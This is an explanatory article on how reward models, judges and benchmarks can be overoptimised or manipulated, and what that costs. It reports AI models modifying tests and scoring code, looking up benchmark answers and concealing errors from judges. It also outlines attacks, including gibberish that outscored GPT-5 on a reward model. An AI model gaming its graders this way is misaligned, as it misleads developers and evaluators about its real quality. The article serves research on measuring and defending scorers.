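# The cost of manipulating reward models and benchmark scores

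## Scores, true values and the cost of separating them

Developers of large language models use scores during training to determine which responses a model becomes more likely to give, and after training to rank the model against its rivals. In both cases, the score is a substitute for a quality that nobody can measure directly at the scale required, such as whether careful human judges would find an answer correct and useful. Here, "true value" means that quality, and "scorer" means anything that produces scores, including a reward model, a judge model, a human labeller or voter, a test dataset, or a grading program.

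A score can diverge from the true value without anyone intending it, or because someone manipulates it. Displacement is the size of that gap, measured in points or ranks. Anyone deciding how far to trust a score needs to know roughly what it would take for different people to move it.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred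 the second answer.

A reward model turns many such choices into a number for each response. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

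Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that an annotator picks Ramaphosa. The training loss for this pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The annotator picked Ramaphosa, so the loss is 0.31. It would have been 1.31 if the annotator had picked Zuma. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset, which for this pair means widening the gap between the two scores. At a gap of 3.0, the probability reaches 95% and the loss falls to 0.05.

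A reward model's predicted preference between two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the higher-scored response the same 73% as any other pair 1.0 apart, so a reward of 102 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and recommends checking it on comparisons held out from training, on calibration and on the behaviour it leads to. Displacement in a reward model's score must also be measured against a reference response. If two answers are equally good and one has its score inflated by 1.0, the predicted preference for that answer rises from 50% to 73%.

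A single label also doesn't show why an answer was chosen. The Ramaphosa answer names the right man, but it is also longer and more cautious. The reward model has to learn from many pairs which features are preferred, and if long answers won often enough in the data, length itself will raise the score.

In practice, developers build the reward model from an existing language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss in one pass over human preference pairs.

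The finished reward model then goes to work in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard recipe first trains a language model to imitate good human-written answers, then fits the reward model, then optimises the language model against it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he still updates, describes the last stage as a loop. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The loop often runs for thousands or millions of batches. What it maximises is

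$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

the average score minus a charge for moving the model's output distribution $\pi$ away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The distance is the KL divergence, in nats, which also serves as a unit for how much optimisation a run has spent. The charge exists because everybody involved expects the reward model to be wrong somewhere. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may wander far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

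### Judges, benchmarks and leaderboards

A judge model is a language model prompted to grade a response or choose between two. It is appealing mainly because it requires no preference data of its own. Lambert reports that judge models tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests of scoring accuracy.

A fixed benchmark is a set of tasks with a grading method, which is often automatic, such as comparing an answer with a stored one or running the submitted code. Every model faces the same tasks, so results are comparable, but developers also have a reason to train models on those tasks in advance. A voting leaderboard uses votes instead of stored answers. Visitors read two models' responses to the same prompt and vote for one, and the operator fits a rating for each model to the votes, commonly with the Bradley-Terry formula again. This rating takes the place of $r$, but it applies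 to a whole model instead of one response.

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same task, assigning a goodness score to generated content. He finds that fewer than 10% of the papers cited in the two fields are citations from one field to the other, and he blames this separation for repeated pitfalls, including spurious correlations and reward hacking. A weakness known in one kind of scorer is therefore worth looking for in other kinds.

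### Goodhart's law, with and without an opponent

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in the 1990s. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's law is more a warning than a theorem, and both wordings are too strong if taken literally.

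El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on how often it makes very large errors. Write the score as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true value and $\xi$ the error. Optimising means keeping only responses that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. A response can pass because $G$ is high or because $\xi$ is high. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case in which both follow bell curves. If they are independent and $G$ has three times the variance of $\xi$, then at very high thresholds about three quarters of the score is true value and one quarter is error. The error keeps growing as the threshold rises, but so does the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, and it shows that a large gap between score and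 true value doesn't prove that optimisation did harm. When extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the top scores can consist almost wholly of error. The true value then levels off or, in one example they construct, falls to its minimum.

Training can find and reinforce a scorer's errors without anyone intending it, because an error that raises the score has the same effect on the optimiser as a real improvement in quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that the scorer's training data barely covered, where superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone dominate the score.

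Majka and El-Mhamdi state that they do not model an adversary. This limitation matters because the frequency of a scorer's errors is a poor guide to what happens when someone searches for them. A scorer that almost never errs badly on ordinary responses may still have one flaw that is easy to exploit, which is all an adversary needs. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant named this case adversarial Goodhart in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists it beside three mechanisms that need no adversary: the score correlates imperfectly with the goal, the correlation breaks down at extremes, or the score and the goal share a cause without one producing the other.

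Reward hacking covers both situations. It means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to reward, whether or not anyone intended it. (Wang and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which the true value must also fall.) NIST, the US standards institute, took a similar position on cheating in AI evaluations in late 2025. It said that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understands.

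*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study adversarial Goodhart, in which a model actively manipulates the measure used to score it, because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. It warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. By early 2025, according to NIST, researchers at the evaluation organisation METR had watched models modify tests and scoring code to get higher scores. *CheatBench* (2026) finds that cheating is common among current AI agents across ten categories of task. One of those categories is sycophancy, which involves no tampering with a grader, so the overall rate should not be read as a rate of deliberate manipulation.

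### What manipulation costs, and to whom

Manipulation cost is the least that a given actor must spend to reach a displacement of at least $d$:

$$C(d) = \min\{\,\text{spend}(s) : s \in S,\ \text{displacement}(s) \geq d\,\}.$$

$S$ is the set of strategies open to that actor. If none of them reaches $d$, the cost is infinite. The formula defines a cost only once the actor and their access are specified, because these determine $S$. For example, a developer who holds the test questions can train on them, but an outsider who can only submit text can't. An outsider can also search far more efficiently with a copy of the scorer's weights than with only its outputs. The cost also needs a unit. Nats, labels and votes can't be added together, and converting them to money gives a figure that changes with prices.

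| Actor | What the actor controls | Unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | The weights of the model in training, and through them the responses that reach the scorer | Optimisation: KL divergence in nats, or responses sampled |
| Outsider | Text submitted to a reward model or judge | Queries, computing time |
| Labeller | Their own preference labels | Corrupted labels, as a number or a share of the dataset |
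| Voter | Votes on a leaderboard | False votes, which also have a price in dollars |
| Developer | Training data, and the choice of which model versions to enter and which results to publish | Training examples, model versions, money |
| Model under test | Its actions during the test, including any files and tools within reach | Attempts, steps or tokens |

Published attacks give only upper bounds on $C(d)$. A successful attack shows that the cost is at most what the attacker spent, while a failed attack shows only that one strategy was not enough at that budget. Establishing a lower bound requires ruling out every cheaper strategy, which is rarely possible for a large neural network. A cleverer attacker can therefore lower most figures for manipulation cost.

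Measuring $d$ is difficult because it requires the true value. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) reports a "gaming gap", the average difference between what an audited party reports and the true figure, which is available in that kind of benchmark. Elsewhere, an evaluator has to buy trusted scores for a sample, or block a suspected route to inflated scores and see how much scores fall. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark answers online and blocked their access to Hugging Face, the site that hosts many of the benchmarks. NIST reports that performance then fell by about 15%. This estimates the gain from one route and excludes any gains from others.

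### When manipulation pays

An actor who can afford a displacement may still have no reason to want it. Economists have analysed such choices since Gary Becker's work on law enforcement in 1968, and *Cheating in Ranking Systems* (2019) applies the approach to applications that fake their reviewer ratings on a platform. Manipulation pays when

$$G > C + pF,$$

where $G$ here stands for the expected gain, $C$ for the manipulation cost, $p$ for the probability of detection and $F$ for the penalty. Detection often cancels the gain as well. If the displacement is worth $V$ to an actor who escapes notice, then $G = (1-p)V$, which is how *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) sets up the problem. It also counts as cost only what misreporting requires beyond honest reporting. Manipulation then stops paying once $p$ reaches $(V - C)/(V + F)$.

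In an invented example, a higher leaderboard rank is worth $100,000 to a developer, reaching it dishonestly costs $20,000, the penalty is $150,000 and the chance of detection is 30%. The developer has a 70% chance of escaping detection, so the expected gain is $70,000. Subtracting the $20,000 cost and the $45,000 expected penalty leaves an average profit of $5,000. Manipulation would break even at a detection rate of 32%. If the operator doubles the cost of manipulation, the developer loses $15,000 on average and the break-even rate drops to 24%. With the original cost and no penalty, the operator would have to catch 80% of attempts to eliminate the profit.

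Detection can deter cheating much less if it comes late. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) considers volunteers who cheat only to see their names on a list of top participants, and points out that removing them from the list is then enough of a penalty. But a developer who has already used a high rank to announce a product keeps the publicity after losing the rank. If detection comes too late to take back any of the $100,000, the break-even rate in the example rises from 32% to 53%.

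Many scorers have little or no penalty for manipulation, but an operator can add one. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a platform on which participants deposit collateral and forfeit it for malicious tests. Larger penalties alone may not deter manipulation, however. In two of the enforcement regimes that *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models, raising the penalty does not reduce violations, because the enforcer responds by monitoring less.

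The condition also assumes an actor who weighs losses. A training process does not, so only the manipulation cost and later correction matter, unless the developer builds a penalty into the score. A penalty applied to the model under test during training falls only on the cheating that graders catch. It may reduce cheating or make it harder to catch, which lowers $p$. Wang and colleagues list concealed errors among the ways models exploit their judges.

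## Estimating how much optimisation a reward model withstands

A training process has nothing to lose from inflating its scores, so a developer needs to know how much optimisation it takes to separate the score from the true value. The usual unit is the KL divergence that appears in the training objective. For a prompt $x$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

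We can estimate the KL divergence of a trained model from its starting model by sampling many responses from the trained model across many prompts. For each response, we divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model and take the natural logarithm, then average the results. If a model has learned to give only the best 5% of its former responses, in their former proportions, each of them is now 20 times as likely, so the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

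Best-of-n sampling optimises without any training. The starting model writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Take a response that outscores a share $u$ of everything the starting model might write. It wins if the other $n-1$ responses all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, and it has $n$ chances to appear, so selection makes it $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

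$$K_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-20 therefore comes to 2.0 nats, best-of-1,000 to 5.9 and best-of-8,000 to 8.0. When $n$ is large, drawing ten times as many samples adds about 2.3 nats.

This formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this, and traced the gap to the assumption that the starting model never writes the same response twice. In one example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. Selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and keeps growing as n increases. The formula is close for long free-form responses, where repeats are rare, but can be far too high for yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.

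### Where the true value peaks

Overoptimisation begins where further optimisation of the score stops raising the true value. Finding that point requires many trusted judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided the expense of human judges by replacing them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were defined as the true value. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

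Gold scores first rose and then fell. Two curves fitted them well. With $x$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for constants that depend on the reward model,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = x(a - bx), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = x(a - b\log x).$$

$R$ is the average gain in gold score over the starting model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $x = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score.) At twice the KL divergence of the peak, the gain is 83% of its peak value, and at four times it is zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $x = e^{a/b-1}$, and its gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

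The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to best-of-1,000, about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to best-of-60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation, with $b$ falling smoothly for both methods as parameter count grew. The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones didn't.

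The KL penalty in the training objective was a weak safeguard. It made training settle at a lower KL divergence, much as stopping the run early would have, but the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. The proxy score was higher with the penalty, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

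A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons may be a poor guide to how much optimisation it withstands. The gold-and-proxy experiments gave weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the optimised model. Reward models of similar accuracy led to different outcomes. One likely reason is that held-out comparisons contain mostly ordinary responses, while optimisation moves the model towards unusual ones.

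The gold-and-proxy design treats the gold model's scores as true value, even when the gold model is mistaken. The paper's appendix gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which is the right answer. Out of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.95, and the gold score also rose, from 0.48 to 0.55, although the answer had become wrong. With careful human judges, the peak might come earlier.

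### The least optimisation that an error needs

The fitted curves describe reward models that someone has already optimised against. For a new reward model, a developer can use the size of its errors on the starting model's responses, and an assumption about how rare large errors are, to calculate the minimum amount of optimisation needed to manipulate it.

Write the score as $V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, shifted so that its average under the starting model is zero. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale $s$ if, for every number $t$,

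$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{tX}\right] \le e^{t^2 s^2/2}.$$

Roughly, this means that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far any average can move when a distribution moves by $K$ nats: $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{f}]$. Setting $f = tX$ and dividing by a positive $t$ gives

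$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X] \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$. An average error of $d$ therefore needs at least

$$K \ge \frac{d^2}{2s^2} \text{ nats.}$$

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this argument to bound gains in true value, and the argument works just as well for error.

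| Average error | Least KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n with that KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1s | 0.5 | 3 to 4 |
| 2s | 2 | about 20 |
| 3s | 4.5 | about 240 |
| 4s | 8 | about 8,000 |
| 6s | 18 | about 180 million |

Suppose trusted judges rescore a sample of ordinary responses and find that the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.5 points. A run that stays within 2 nats can't inflate the average score by more than 1.0 point, and a run within 8 nats can't inflate it by more than 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 1.0 point would turn an even preference into a 73% preference, and 2.0 points would turn it into 88%. An average of several scorers has its own $s$, which depends on how correlated their errors are.

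The bound limits only an average across prompts, so the error on some prompts can be much larger. A run that averages 2 nats per prompt could use 20 nats on each of a tenth of its prompts and none on the rest. The average error on that tenth could then reach 6.3s.

Reaching the minimum would require spending every nat on error. Training pursues the score, so some of the optimisation goes into true value as well. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $v$ and $s$, then $K$ nats spent as efficiently as possible on the score raise the two parts by

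$$\Delta V = \frac{v^2}{\sqrt{v^2+s^2}}\sqrt{2K}, \qquad \Delta X = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{v^2+s^2}}\sqrt{2K}.$$

In the earlier case, where the true value has three times the variance of the error, 8 nats of optimisation raise the score by 8s, of which 6s is true value and 2s is error. Those 8 nats are four times the table's minimum for an error of 2s, and the model has also improved a great deal. The true value never peaks in this case, but gold scores in the OpenAI experiments did, so independent bell curves can't be the whole explanation.

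### Heavy tails and dependent errors

An error has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the bound fails for such errors. For any target average score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some model meets both. Such a model gives responses with enormous errors, but so rarely that they add little to the KL divergence.

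In an invented example, the error exceeds $z$ with probability $1/z^3$ for every $z$ above 1, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.87. The starting model gives responses with errors above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A new model that gives them once in a hundred outputs makes them ten million times as likely, but because this affects only 1% of outputs, its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.15 nats. Its average error is 15 points higher. A model that instead gives errors above 100,000 once in every 10,000 outputs has the same rise in average error, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If the error followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a rise of 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

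The true value hardly changes in such a model, provided its distribution isn't heavy-tailed, because almost all outputs stay the same. A KL penalty can't prevent this, since there is almost no KL divergence to penalise. The theorem proves only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will usually find them. Capping the score rules them out but has drawbacks too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which can make huge real gains and losses but would have no reason to take them into account if its rewards were capped.

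A sample of ordinary responses can't show which kind of tail a reward model has. 8 nats of optimisation are enough to select responses that the starting model gives once in 8,000 attempts, and a thousand trusted scores contain very little information about responses that rare.

Dependence between the error and the true value causes different trouble. The derivation of $s\sqrt{2K}$ never assumed independence, so the limit on the average error still holds. But the true value may stop rising. Kwa and colleagues imagine true values that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a scorer that is exactly right except on mediocre responses, those with true values between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Mediocre responses with a lucky error reach a score of 6 more than a million times as often as responses that deserve it. As the threshold rises, the average true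 value of the responses that pass it settles at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection favours the best of the mediocre responses.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi use "benign" only for cases in which the true value keeps rising to its maximum. They call Goodhart's law weak if the true value stays below some level short of the maximum, as in the example of the mediocre responses, and strong if it falls to its minimum.

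For bell curves whose covariance is $c$, they show that at high thresholds the true value makes up a share of the score equal to

$$\frac{v^2 + c}{v^2 + s^2 + 2c}.$$

This share is positive whenever the true value varies more than the error, so the outcome is benign. When the error varies more, the share can be negative. With $v^2 = 1$, $s^2 = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, for example, true value falls by 0.25 points for each extra point of score, so light tails do not guarantee a benign outcome either.

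Their strong case combines a heavy tail with errors that are largest where the true value is lowest. In this case, the expected true value falls in proportion to $m^{-(b-1)}$, where $m$ is the threshold and $b$ is larger for lighter tails. Doubling the threshold cuts the true value to a quarter if $b$ is 3 and to an eighth if $b$ is 4. Here the lighter tail does more harm, so a developer can't rank scorers by tail thickness alone.

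The limited evidence on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, except for an ambiguous result when the larger model scored random tokens. The researchers also searched for high-scoring text. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. But it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. They searched only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't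 prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

If the errors really are light-tailed, dependence is the natural explanation for the peaks in gold score, and Kwa and colleagues favour it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a learned preference for length, where optimisation can push answers far beyond the lengths at which longer was better. A developer can thus use $s\sqrt{2K}$ to estimate the largest average inflation in an ordinary training run, though the estimate depends on an untested assumption about the tail. It doesn't locate the peak, because finding the peak requires trusted scores on responses that have already been through optimisation.

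### What more preference data buys

The experiments of 2022 showed that more comparisons help but produced no clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget.

The reasoning is simple. In their model the true values of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes a share $p$ of all responses relevant. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Nothing distinguishes the responses that nobody compared, so the best a model can do is to find the best of those $2pM$. The largest of many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Together with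 the KL limit derived above, this gives a maximum gain of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling, though it can still add error.

If 1,000 comparisons are relevant to a typical prompt, they support 7.6 nats of optimisation. Ten times as many support 9.9 nats, which raises the maximum gain by 14%. Doubling the original 7.6 nats to 15.2 would take about 2 million relevant comparisons. Even the 2.3 nats added by ten times the data may be optimistic. Aouad and colleagues also prove what can be achieved by comparing every pair within a fixed set of responses, and with that procedure ten times the data adds only half as much.

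They tested the law by repeating the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data held 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of responses each, and the researchers raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation across ten values of $M$, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$.

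However, a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than the proposed law for that proxy. The two are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and its square root is almost a straight line over that range. For the two larger proxies, the square root fit better without label noise. Noise that changed a third of the labels lowered the figures to between 94.7% and 96.3% but didn't change the pattern.

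These results are good evidence that returns to preference data diminish steeply. They are weaker evidence for the figure of 2.3 nats, because the fits concern the height of the peak, while the figure comes from the theory, which includes no method for measuring $p$. Aouad and colleagues also tested only labels from a model, and they selected or reweighted sampled responses without training a language model on the scores. A developer who has found the peak for one dataset could use 2.3 nats as a generous guess at how far ten times as much data would move it, and should then measure the peak again.

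### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The language model then serves as its own reward model, with an implicit score proportional to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

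Overoptimisation also occurs with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested seven strengths of KL constraint and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, most runs performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

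The reinforcement learning curve from the 2022 experiments fitted these win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in $K$. The best-of-n form, which is quadratic in $\sqrt{K}$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so we can't tell from these data which of those two shapes is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how weakly the comparisons constrain the model. In their example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons of the first two, with each preferred once. The DPO loss is lowest whenever those two are equally likely. A model can therefore minimise it by giving each of them half the time, or by almost always giving the third, which no annotator has seen. Real datasets leave the same kind of gap because they cover a tiny share of possible responses. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial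 probability to sequences outside the data.

The bound $s\sqrt{2K}$ is of little use for DPO because it assumes that the scorer stays fixed while the language model changes, and in DPO the two are the same network. The accuracy of the implicit score can't replace the bound, since Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relation between accuracy and win rate among models of the same size. The remaining option is to check intermediate versions of the model against trusted scores, starting well before the end of the first pass through the training data.

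### How far KL divergence works as a unit

The main objection to all these figures is that a nat of KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in every method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning reached its best gold score, and declined from it, at far higher KL divergence than best-of-n did. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. Reinforcement learning changes the model a little at every step, and without a KL penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change is unrelated to the score. For example, shifting a model from British to American spelling increases KL divergence without necessarily changing either the score or the true value.

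The objection holds for comparisons between methods. A developer who finds that best-of-n peaks at 6 nats can't conclude that a reinforcement learning run should stop there, because that would probably be too early. The proxy score transfers better between methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak.

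The objection doesn't affect the lower bound, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the model moved. A method that wastes nats produces less error than its KL divergence would allow. A small KL divergence therefore limits the average error of a fixed, light-tailed scorer under any method, but the error can be small even when the divergence is large.

Nats also don't convert into computation at a fixed rate. Best-of-8,000 requires generating 8,000 responses each time someone prompts the model. A trained model that has moved 8 nats generates only one, because its developer did the computation for that movement once, during training. The best-of-n column in the table shows how rare the selected responses are, but it can greatly overstate the computation that reinforcement learning needs to reach them. No KL limit applies to an outsider who submits a single chosen response to a scorer,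 because that attack doesn't need a trained model.

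## Estimating the effort of a direct attack on a reward model or judge

An outsider can seek a high score by searching for text that the scorer overrates, and the effort this takes depends first on what the attacker can see. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests process reward models, which grade a mathematical solution step by step, at three levels of access. An attacker with no access can only submit changes prepared in advance. One who sees scores can train a language model to raise them. One who holds the weights can calculate how each token, or word fragment, affects the score. With the weights, 100-token sequences were enough to push scores for logically flawed reasoning above 0.9. An attacker with more access can still use every attack that needs less, so extra access can reduce the effort required but never increase it.

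An estimate for a given level of access needs the number of scorer queries, the computing time, and the scores of a strong honest answer and of random text. Comparing the attack's score with the honest answer's shows whether the attack would beat it. The random text's score is what the scorer normally gives worthless text, so the difference between it and the attack's score is how far the attack raised the score.

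### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B using only its scores. This reward model has 8 billion parameters and had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In the most successful attack, a language model wrote a response, a table replaced each of its tokens with another, and the reward model scored the resulting gibberish. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the table never changed, the language model could learn which tokens would turn into high-scoring gibberish.

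The gibberish scored −18.15 on average before training and +43.78 after. GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts averaged +17.48, and random text averaged −3.42. All 800 attack responses, eight per prompt, scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, while none of the random texts did. For one prompt, a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attack produced repeated programming terms mixed with scraps of several languages. This text scored +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story.

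The gibberish should score no higher than random text, so its score is inflated by about 47 points. On average, it scores 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large implies that an annotator would have a one in 260 billion chance of preferring GPT-5's answer.

The training data held 10,000 prompts, and the language model wrote eight responses to each, so one pass through the data took 80,000 score queries. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many passes they made, but three would have taken 240,000 queries. The model's average score passed GPT-5's average of +17.48 partway through training, so beating GPT-5 on average took fewer queries than reaching the final score.

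We can also roughly estimate the computing cost. At up to 2,048 tokens per response, one pass involves at most 164 million tokens. Reading or writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the attacking model also has 8 billion parameters, writing, scoring and learning from one pass takes about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. An A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, would need 35 hours at a third of its peak speed. Generating text is usually less efficient, but even if a pass took four days, it would cost only $192 at an assumed $2 an hour. The reward model's weights are public, so an attacker can run it privately, where no operator can limit or notice the queries.

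An attacker who needs only one win, on any prompt, can succeed with far less effort. Before any training, 9 of the 800 gibberish responses beat GPT-5's answers, so a win would take about 90 attempts on average. Those wins may all have come from a few prompts on which GPT-5 scored badly, so an attacker who has to win on a particular prompt can't rely on this figure.

The attack also worked on a second reward model, built from Qwen3-8B. The attack's gibberish scored +14.81 on average, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5's answers and −7.94 for random text, and it outscored GPT-5's answer 93% of the time.

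Response length affected the score in a variant that replaced the fixed table with a mismatch between the two models' vocabularies. Gibberish from this variant averaged more than +30 at 2,048 tokens, but only about +7 when the researchers cut it to 1,792. A limit of 1,792 tokens would therefore have kept its average below GPT-5's. However, the language model had trained on responses of up to 2,048 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much effort an attack designed for a shorter limit would take.

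### One answer to every question

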